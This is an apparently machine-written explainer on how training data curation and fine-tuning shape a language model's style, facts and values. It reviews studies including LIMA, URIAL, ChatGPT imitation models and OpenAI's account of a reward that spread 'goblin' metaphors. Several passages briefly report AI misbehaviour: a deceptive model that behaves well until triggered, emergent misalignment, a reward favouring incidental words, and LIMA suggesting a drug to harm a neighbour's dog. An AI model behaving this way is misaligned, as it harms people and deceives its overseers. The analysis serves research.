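# Controlling Factual and Value Content in Language Models Through Training Data Curation

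## What training data curation is meant to control

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of its abilities come from the text its developers train it on, so they prepare that text carefully. They discard some of it, show some to the model more often, rewrite some, and have other models write more. This is called training data curation. Much of it has routine aims, such as removing spam or improving a model's arithmetic. Developers also curate text to control what a model asserts about the world and what it recommends or refuses, but it is less clear that this changes the model in the ways they intend.

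Researchers often find that a model trained on new text readily picks up its tone and vocabulary, but absorbs its facts and values weakly or not at all. There are decent theoretical reasons to expect this, but some experiments contradict it. To judge the theory or the experiments, we need to know when in training the text is added, how the developer processed it, and how to tell a change in style from a change in content.

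### Where the text goes in

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Few companies publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents every stage of training for a family of models, along with the data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens that were chosen more carefully and were heavy in code, mathematics and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens accustomed the model to long documents. To turn the model into a chatbot, the team then fine-tuned it on example answers, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which a score for each output (the reward signal) makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For the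 larger model, the stages through long-document training took about 47 days, and the chatbot training took about nine.

The boundaries between training phases are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and posttraining that is smaller than the first and larger than the second. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, based on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. A developer who starts from someone else's finished base model can also continue next-token training on text from a single field, such as medicine, which is called continued pretraining.

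The training stage matters because a developer can leave a text out during pretraining, but anyone who starts from a finished model can only add to the text it was trained on.

### What a developer can do to the text

*Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes curation as assigning each available document a probability that the model will train on it. Filtering sets some of those probabilities to zero and leaves the rest equal. The rules can be very crude. DeepMind's Gopher filters kept documents of between 50 and 100,000 words, and the C4 web corpus excluded pages containing any word on a list of bad words. Another C4 rule, which checks the punctuation at the end of a line and ignores content, removes roughly 30% of all tokens.

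Learned filters do better, but a document's style still affects their decisions. One widely used filter, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages for educational value. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the filter's decision on about 7% of them. In another experiment they review, selecting documents for their writing style produced the model with the lowest perplexity (it predicted unseen text best), but that model performed hardly better on tasks than one trained on randomly chosen documents.

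Reweighting lets the probabilities take any value. The historical example is OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports that it went through Wikipedia's roughly 3 billion tokens 3.4 times on average but saw less than half of the 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages. The model therefore saw each Wikipedia token nearly eight times as often as each web token, on average, though Wikipedia made up only 3% of the training mix and the web pages 60%. Olmo 3 uses a later form of this method, which shows the model more of the documents that score well for quality.

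Rewriting keeps a document but changes its wording. *Recycling the Web* (2025) used a language model to rewrite web text and mixed the result one to one with original pages, which improved performance overall. Rewriting is usually meant to improve style without changing content, but *DataOrchestra* (2026) lists factual errors among the known risks of synthetic text, so rewriting for style can change facts by mistake.

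Generating produces new text without an original document. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for example, includes synthetic worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Generating gives a developer the most freedom of the four operations, because the developer chooses the text's claims, its attitudes and how often each recurs.

### Telling style, facts and values apart

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on an animal charity's publications. The documents are chatty and address the reader as "you". A few mention that the charity runs a wildlife hospital in Leeds, and nearly all assume that shoppers should pay more to spare animals pain. The chattiness is a matter of style, which includes vocabulary, tone, length and format, and can change while the claims in an answer stay the same. The claim about the hospital is factual content, something the model may assert about the world after fine-tuning.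 The view that shoppers should pay more is value content, which means whatever a model favours, refuses or recommends.

A test of style has to hold the claims fixed. For example, a tester can ask the tuned model and the original to explain compound interest, check that both explanations are correct, and see whether a judge can tell which model wrote which. The result doesn't depend on what other facts the model knows or what values it holds. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, built a similar test. They rewrote the same pool of chatbot conversations in ten tones, fine-tuned a model on each, and had an evaluator match the models' replies to the tones. Keeping the subject constant matters because software that sorts texts by style may be sorting them partly by topic. *Style or Content?* (2026) describes a probe for this problem, which freezes a trained style classifier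 and measures how well its internal representation still identifies the same passage in a different style.

A test of factual content should ask for information that a model's manner or attitude can't supply. For example, "In which city would the charity's vets treat an injured fox?" has a one-word answer, Leeds. The wording should also differ from the training text. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, define knowledge as stored information abstracted from the form in which the model encountered it, and they test it with sentence patterns that the model has not seen for the person being asked about. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, test each invented passage at three depths: with a sentence taken from it verbatim, with a paraphrase, and with a statement that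 requires combining several of its sentences. The untuned model should take the same test, since it might guess the right answer without the training.

To test a model's values, evaluators should record what it chooses in a situation that the training documents never mention. For example, a prompt could describe two egg suppliers in the same flat prose, including their prices and cages, and evaluators would record only which one the model recommends. Remembered facts give no advantage because the prompt contains all the relevant information. Recommending the cheaper, crueller supplier counts as a failure, even in a chatty tone. Evaluators would want many such cases, with the order of the options swapped, before concluding anything.

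The categories are easier to separate in this example than in ordinary text. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) trained a system to split headlines into content and style and reports that it did not work very well, because "style" turned out to be mostly grammatical structure. Zhao and colleagues point out that one can move from style to fact in small steps: writing in British English, writing as if one were British, acting as an athlete competing for England at the World Cup, and acting as if England had won it. By the last step the model has learned a false fact, but it is hard to say at which step it stopped learning a style. The tests still give different answers in clear cases, which are the cases needed to say that a dataset taught one thing and not another.

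### Why style may be cheaper to learn

In pretraining, and whenever a developer trains on plain documents, the model's weights change so as to reduce the next-token loss. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives the standard account in words. For a document of T tokens, the formula is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if the model gave it a probability near 0. The formula doesn't distinguish facts or important tokens from others, so "Leeds" and "you" each contribute one term to the sum.

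Suppose, for illustration, that the charity's publications come to 1,000 documents, each with 100 tokens that reflect the house style. That gives 100,000 training signals for the style. If five of the documents mention the hospital, in three tokens each, that gives 15 training signals for the hospital. The ratio is nearly 7,000 to one.

A hospital token can give a stronger training signal than a style token, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the model already gives each style token a probability of 0.9 and each hospital token a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 0.1 per style token and 6.9 per hospital token (using natural logarithms). The total losses are roughly 10,500 for style and 104 for the hospital, still a ratio of about a hundred to one. There is also less to learn about style than about facts. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a writing tone contains about 5 bits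 of information, while a set of encyclopaedia articles contains hundreds of separate facts, and learning one does little to help the model learn the next.

It is harder to say where values fall in this count. A preference can affect many sentences, but a writer with a different preference could equally have written most of them, so each is weak evidence. Values may fall somewhere in between, but this is a guess.

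Experiments on how models acquire facts are reasonably consistent with the idea that models learn regularities shared by many documents before they learn particulars. Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on synthetic biographies and found that a model first learns overall statistics, such as which universities are common, then makes no progress for a while, and then learns which person went where. The length of the stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people. These statistics are not a matter of style, so the result supports only the general point about shared regularities. Chang and colleagues inserted invented facts into the pretraining of a model with 7 billion parameters. Each encounter with a fact immediately raised the probability of the right words, but the gain faded as training moved on to other text.

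A new fact may also have to compete with an old one. If the pretraining text put the hospital in York, what the model learned from that text stays in the weights after fine-tuning. There is some evidence that older knowledge lasts better. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) looked at facts that researchers had changed with a technique called ROME. The model gave the new answers a probability above 99%, against around 60% for facts it had learned in the ordinary way, but the ordinary facts held steady when training continued and the edited ones did not. In one case the edited answer dropped out of the model's top three after one and a half passes through the new data. Because ROME alters weights directly, without any training text, this is only indirect evidence about facts taught through fine-tuning. Older knowledge can also weaken, since *Retentive or Forgetful?*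 (2023) found that a pretrained model's existing memory suffers when it learns something closely related.

The counting argument explains why an ordinary dataset, in which the style appears throughout and the fact almost never, teaches the style first. But it supports a weaker conclusion than its ratio suggests, because the developer can change the number of signals for the fact. That number was 15 in the example, but generating 10,000 documents that each mention the hospital once would raise it to 30,000. Chang and colleagues found that showing a model the same passage ten times produced larger gains than showing it ten different wordings, but those gains faded faster, and the two methods were about level by the end of the run. With varied wordings, the model did almost as well on a paraphrase as on the original sentence. Zhao and colleagues found no fundamental difference between teaching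 a model a style and teaching it a fact after they controlled for the quantity and kind of information, the format of the training text and the form of the test. So the counting argument does not establish the superficial alignment hypothesis, the stronger claim that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mainly selects a format and style.

### Levers that are not data

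All of this concerns the trained model alone, which Lin distinguishes from the deployed system that people use. Several parts of that system can produce the effects a developer hopes to get from curated text. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before every conversation, retrieval supplies source documents when it answers, and an output filter blocks or replaces answers after it produces them. None of these changes the model's weights, unlike the reward signal. Lin objects to the idea that the reward signal adds a removable filter to a neutral core, because it alters the same weights that encode the model's knowledge.

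Every result in the charity example could be produced without training on the charity's documents. Two lines in a system prompt would make the model chatty, retrieval would supply the information about Leeds, and raters who gave high scores to kind-hearted answers would teach the model to show concern for the hens. An output filter could hide a failure in any of these. Someone who talks to the finished chatbot sees only the combined effect and can't tell which method produced which result.

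To attribute a model's behavior to curated data, researchers need a comparison model with the same starting point, later training, prompt and filters, but without the curated text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows this pattern with OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, using identical post-training settings for the treated model and its control. Such pairs are rare at full scale, partly because of cost. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that a single run of their larger model, from the start of training to evaluation, would cost $2.75 million in rented chips, and training a control from scratch would cost most of that again.

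With commercial chatbots, outsiders usually have no control. Elon Musk has spoken of rewriting the training corpus of Grok, his company's chatbot, and has asked users of X for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Grok produced pro-Nazi posts in 2025. In *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, Snoswell thinks that two instructions in Grok's published system prompt were likely key factors, and adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the company ever used the facts Musk asked for.

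## What fine-tuning changes: experiments on style and knowledge

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Pretraining text comes in many formats, such as forum arguments, exam papers and recipe books. If the hypothesis is right, a pretrained model can already imitate all of them, and chat training only teaches it to keep to the one that suits a helpful assistant. A fairly small set of examples should then be enough for chat training, which the team could test.

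### A thousand examples

The team assembled 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. Three quarters came from websites (Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction). The team wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They chose prompts on many subjects but kept the answers similar in style. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only popular answers and removed any that were short or in the first person. In the wikiHow answers, they replaced the usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer". They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on the set, without reinforcement learning.

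Crowd workers compared pairs of answers from the resulting model, LIMA, and commercial chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and Google Bard's in 58%. LIMA also tended to beat a model that the team had fine-tuned from the same LLaMA on 52,000 examples from another dataset. When the team trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat. But adding 30 multi-turn conversations to LIMA's original thousand examples raised its share of excellent replies in live conversations from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples are unlikely to teach a model to hold a conversation, so the team concluded that LIMA already had the ability and the examples only brought it out.

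These results fit the hypothesis but test only part of it, because none of them compares LIMA's knowledge with LLaMA's. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects that the evidence is unusually sparse and includes no benchmark tests. On values, it argues that a few examples of good behaviour are equally consistent with an honest assistant and with a deceptive character who behaves well until something triggers him, so for a model that predicts text, the examples don't rule out the deceptive character.

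That argument is speculative, but LIMA's safety results were mixed. The training set included 13 examples of fully or partly rejecting a harmful or toxic request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to supply a celebrity's address, but when someone wrote that they wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested a drug and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues observe that unsafe answers were more likely when the malicious intent was implicit.

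### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They took pairs of models, each consisting of a base model fresh from pretraining and a chat model that developers had made from it, such as Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. First they gave the chat model a question q and let it write a complete answer, always choosing its most probable token. Then they went through the answer one position at a time. At position t they gave the base model the same question and everything the chat model had written so far, and looked up how highly the base model ranked the token that the chat model wrote next:

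$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

Here o_t is the chat model's token at position t. If its rank is 1, both models would have written the same token, and Lin and colleagues call the position unshifted. They call the position marginal if the rank is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3.

Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, though the paper also gives a range of 5 to 7% for three pairs of models. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's weight and length were mostly unshifted. Shifts were also concentrated near the start of answers. After about five tokens, the chat model's choice was on average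 among the base model's top five.

It's easy to read too much into these percentages, because the chat model had already begun each answer for the base model. On its own, a base model may repeat the question or make up more questions. With an opening like "Thank you for asking! The" already written, it has much less left to do to act as an assistant.

Counting tokens also ignores how much each token matters. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is about 23 tokens, and if one of them is "cannot", the user may get a refusal where the base model would have given instructions. Lin and colleagues class refusals and safety disclaimers as stylistic, but what a model refuses is value content, so part of the "style" in their results is value content expressed in a few stock words.

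If the two models differ so little, a prompt might make up the difference. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, which consists of a system prompt and three sample answers (1,011 tokens in total). They put it before each question without changing any weights. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. The smallest Llama 2 base model averaged 4.33 with the prompt, compared with 4.47 for its chat version.

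The comparison also included cases where fine-tuning seemed to have done damage. With the URIAL prompt, Mistral-7B correctly stated that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, but the fine-tuned Mistral denied that the name had changed. Lin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a LLaMA model on one instruction dataset cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 42.5 to 30.3. So fine-tuning can make a model's knowledge worse, or at least harder to access, even when it doesn't add any new knowledge.

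### Imitating ChatGPT

A better test of the hypothesis is to fine-tune a model on text from a source with information the model lacks, and check whether it learns any of that information. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. At the time, developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and claiming that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues built similar imitation models from GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online with 27,000 answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

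About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The team then tested factual recall using Natural Questions, a set of short questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31 on it, and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

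| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad conversations made the scores worse. The raters had mostly noticed style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for an imitation model trained on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. That was about as close as possible, since a second answer from ChatGPT matched the first only 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of the imitation model's answers to be authoritative in tone.

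In one example, a user asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both ChatGPT and the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker without technical training would have had little chance of noticing the errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so they were no safeguard either.

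For anyone who has to rely on the answers, this is worse than if the model had learned nothing. Most readers will distrust a rambling, off-topic reply, but after this fine-tuning the model's answers no longer looked unreliable, even though it was no better informed. The result also weakens the earlier evidence. LIMA's 43% against GPT-4 came from crowd workers' judgments, and OpenAI's models gave the URIAL scores, including the one for factual accuracy. Both are decent evidence that a thousand examples or a good prompt can produce an assistant's style, but they provide little evidence about knowledge.

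The drop in scores is harder to interpret than the lack of improvement. Natural Questions gives credit only when an answer exactly matches the reference, so a model trained to reply in full sentences may lose marks even when its answers contain the right facts. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. But the broad data didn't raise accuracy on any benchmark they tried, including MMLU and a coding test. Adding more of it didn't help either, though using a larger base model did.

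For the dataset in the last row of the table, the team gave ChatGPT ten sample questions from Natural Questions and had it generate about 6,000 similar ones, with answers. Training on these raised the larger model's score from 20 to 27, almost two thirds of the way to ChatGPT's. Some of the gain may again come from format, since the examples taught the terse answers that the scoring rewards, and the scores can't separate this effect from new facts. Still, this small dataset, which resembled the test, produced a gain that a much larger set of general conversations did not. Gudibande and colleagues describe copying one narrow skill as feasible, but say that copying ChatGPT as a whole would require an enormous dataset. They also warn that training a model on answers it hasn't already learned may teach it to guess.

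All three experiments are now dated. They used outdated open models of at most 70 billion parameters and compared them with the chatbots of 2023. The experiments also lacked a definition of "superficial", so it was hard to say what result would have refuted the hypothesis. Later researchers have tried to define and measure superficiality.

### Measuring what is superficial

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew the line inside the network. A language model passes the text through a stack of layers, which produce a vector, and a final matrix W turns that vector into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues treat a chat model's improvement over its base model as superficial if they can reproduce it by changing W alone. They froze all the layers of the base model, written f_b below, and trained a correction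 ΔW to bring its predictions as close as possible to the chat model's:

$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(P^{\text{chat}}_t \,\Big\|\, \mathrm{softmax}\big((W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, x_t is the text so far, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The patched model processes a given text exactly as the base model does and can differ only in how it gets from that processing to the next word.

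On average across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the patch reproduced all of the chat models' improvement on tests of toxic and harmful output. It recovered 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The TruthfulQA figure was about 94% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger.

On one maths problem, the patch improves the layout of the model's answer, which helps it use arithmetic it could already do, but the final sum is still wrong. A customer buys doughnuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes, and the base model adds up three prices and ignores the quantities. The patched model works through the problem in steps, as the chat model does, and gets all three subtotals right. It then adds $204, $160 and $330 and gets $894 instead of $694.

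On these tests, refusing a harmful request looks about as superficial as writing a numbered list. Chen and colleagues even reattached the patch to a model that had lost its safety training and recovered 88% of the effect. But harm benchmarks consist largely of plainly harmful requests, so they can't show whether the patched model would have detected what was wrong with the question about the neighbour's dog.

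A superficial change can also be hard to teach. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 2 on LIMA's data, its toxicity score rose from 0.77 to 0.86, while the official chat model scored zero. A small change to the model's last matrix would have removed the toxicity, but training on a thousand examples, only 13 of them about harmful requests, didn't produce that change.

There is something arbitrary about letting only the last matrix count as the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, dropped the question of where the change happens and asked how much information it takes. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. If the program may also use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes

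$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where P_θ is the program P with access to the weights. In these terms the hypothesis is that many tasks which would need a very long program on their own need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

Suppose the task is to solve school maths problems. The program is a Python script plus everything it needs to adapt the model, in compressed form. It might contain a prompt, some training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or a small set of extra weights. The model's own weights and standard software libraries don't count towards its length. LIMA's thousand examples and the URIAL prompt are both programs in this sense and differ mainly in length, so the earlier experiments can be placed on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues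 tried many programs and recorded the best score they found at each length.

The programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, roughly a short paragraph of plain text) brought the largest model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of an ordinary image file, brought it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a program about as long as the 545-byte one raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. Following detailed instructions took longer programs, slightly over a megabyte for the best scores.

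The programs did not work without pretraining. On a copy of the smaller Olmo 3 with random weights, no program the team tried got beyond 1.1% on the maths problems, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. After the developers' own chat training, making programs longer than about a kilobyte barely changed performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and chat training makes it easy to reach. They add that the chat training included training data for both the maths and the instruction-following tests, which could explain part of the effect.

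### The case against

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models of under 10 billion parameters on growing numbers of examples and scored them on standard tests of maths, coding and reasoning. If fine-tuning only taught a format, the scores should have levelled off early. Instead, performance P rose with the number of examples D according to a power law:

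$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Under such a law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplies performance by a fixed factor. If b were 10, for example, each tenfold increase in the number of examples would improve performance by about 26%.

Raghavendra and colleagues' error analysis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* explains why LIMA seemed to show the opposite. On maths and multi-step reasoning, style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, while the reasoning kept improving with more. The LIMA team measured the effect of extra data by asking ChatGPT to grade helpfulness, and if a judge responds mainly to style, its grades will stop rising once the style is in place. Raghavendra and colleagues warn more generally that a single preference vote can mislead on reasoning tasks.

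They also report that models fine-tuned for reasoning could learn and use facts from after their pretraining cutoff better than the pretrained models could. This is the most direct challenge to the original wording, because a model can't have learned about an event from text written before it happened.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues have a fair answer to the first of these findings. Their definition includes the performance level, so a task can take little information to do well but a great deal to do as well as possible. Their results support this. The smallest model they tested, SmolLM3, needed about 6 gigabytes of information to reach its best maths score after pretraining. That is roughly the size of the whole model, which has 3 billion parameters at two bytes each, so the change is too large to call superficial.

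But the reply works partly by making the hypothesis easier to defend. Zhou and colleagues wrote that models learn their knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues claim only that short programs exist for many tasks. They decline to say how short a program must be, or how well it must perform, because they consider any threshold arbitrary. They compare how complex a task is with a pretrained model and without one, but they cannot measure the complexity without one. They also tested maths, translation and instruction following, but not the recall of facts.

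Another objection, from Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models*, is that ordinary fine-tuning, like training on a reward signal, rewrites the weights that hold the model's knowledge. Lin adds that removing the fine-tuning wouldn't leave a neutral model, because the pretraining text has its own norms and omissions. Fine-tuning is therefore not a removable layer on top of the model's knowledge, which helps explain how a chatty dataset could damage factual recall. This doesn't show how much new information fine-tuning adds, because the change to the shared weights could be small.

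Evidence from measurements of weights and layers is mixed. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral and OLMo 2 layer by layer. In the largest OLMo 2, the two versions processed text almost identically up to layer 56 (similarity above 0.98, where 1 is identical), then diverged over the last few layers, to about 0.94. This agrees with the idea that fine-tuning mostly affects how a model turns its processing into words.

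When the team trained only selected layers, the middle ones gave the best results on maths, 37.5% against 28% for a standard method that spreads its changes over all layers. Training only the top fifth made the results worse. So although fine-tuning changes the last layers most, those changes may not be the most useful. The team thinks fine-tuning encodes new information by the same process as pretraining, only with far less data.

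### Which version survives

The original hypothesis has held up fairly well on pretraining. Most of what a chat model can do at maths or translation depends on what it learned in pretraining, and very little extra information may be needed to bring it out. But the hypothesis also claimed that later training teaches only a format. That claim has not held up, because it can't explain the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured, the 42% of the maths improvement that Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce by changing the last matrix, or the use of facts from after the cutoff.

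The surviving version of the claim is that a pretrained model needs little further information to do well at tasks its pretraining prepared it for, and that it picks up the expected style before it improves at anything harder. Fine-tuning can still add new facts, but the training data has to state them, because no cue can bring out a fact that the model was never trained on. A short program could easily contain the location of the animal charity's hospital, but examples of good style don't supply it. A developer who fine-tunes on a few hundred well-written answers should expect the model to sound better informed whether or not it is, and should test its knowledge with factual questions instead of asking people which answer they prefer.

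The hypothesis is least informative about values. The safety tests here mostly measured whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, and these refusals do seem to behave like style. They didn't measure what the model would recommend in situations its training didn't cover. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can produce broad harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, which gives us reason to doubt that small datasets affect only style in such situations.

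## How the word "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental change in a commercial chatbot's style, unlike the deliberate changes in the fine-tuning experiments. From November 2025, ChatGPT put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to make one optional personality sound playful.

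This account comes from OpenAI, which reports percentages without the underlying counts. But the company was able to inspect its reward signals and fine-tuning data.

### Tracing the habit to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time, since a rare word can still be rare after its use nearly triples.

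The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere:

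$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

OpenAI reasons that a general internet trend would have spread the word more evenly. But the system prompt alone could have caused the concentration. The published part of the prompt doesn't refer to creatures, but it includes an instruction to use playful language. OpenAI suspected that training was involved because the word had become more common from one model to the next.

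To check, staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had generated for the same task during reinforcement learning. Comparing outputs for the same task kept requests for fantasy stories, for example, from skewing the result. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

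That figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The goblin answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the word may not have caused the higher scores. This makes little difference to how the habit spread, because the reward applies to the whole output, including incidental words.

### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was used, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared without that prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked the two words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that their use increased by nearly the same relative proportion in both conditions. The absolute increases could still be very different. For example, goblin mentions might start at one per 100 responses with the prompt and one per 7,800 without it. If both rates tripled, there would be two extra mentions per 100 responses with the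 prompt and two extra per 7,800 without it.

Some spread of this kind is unsurprising, since every personality runs on the same weights. An adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can easily make it more likely after another. OpenAI also describes a slower route, which runs through the training data and has five steps:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain a distinctive word. For example, an answer might explain a memory leak as a goblin hoarding memory.
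3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the word turns up more often in the outputs that the model generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as example answers for fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on the examples uses the word even more readily.

Once the word is in the fine-tuning examples, the model learns it as part of a good answer, even without the reward or the Nerdy prompt. Its next outputs then use the word more often, and they may also become training examples. Model-generated text can also pass on traits that are much harder to notice than an overused word.

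The evidence for the last two steps is weaker than the evidence for the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. But it doesn't report training a comparison model without those examples, so we can't tell how much of the spread came from reused data and how much from the shared weights.

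The case is therefore only partly about curated training data. It began with a reward, and curated text came in later, when developers selected some of the model's outputs as examples, presumably for their quality as answers, and those outputs included mentions of the creatures. OpenAI measured only word frequency. It didn't test whether factual errors or preferences in the same outputs spread more slowly, so the case shows that vocabulary spreads easily but gives no evidence that facts or values resist change. A false claim that the reward favoured could have spread through the same five steps.

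### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For later training, the company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words.

These remedies came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The personality's prompt can't explain this increase, so it is the best evidence in OpenAI's account that training had put the habit into the weights.

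Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the standing prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, which OpenAI had posted on GitHub with Codex's open-source code. OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

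Filtering was practical because a program can search any amount of text for "goblin". Someone still had to work out that "pigeon" was a verbal tic and that most uses of "frog" were not. A false belief or a preference would be much harder to filter out, since writers can express it in many ways that share no distinctive word.

### Why chatbots say "delve"

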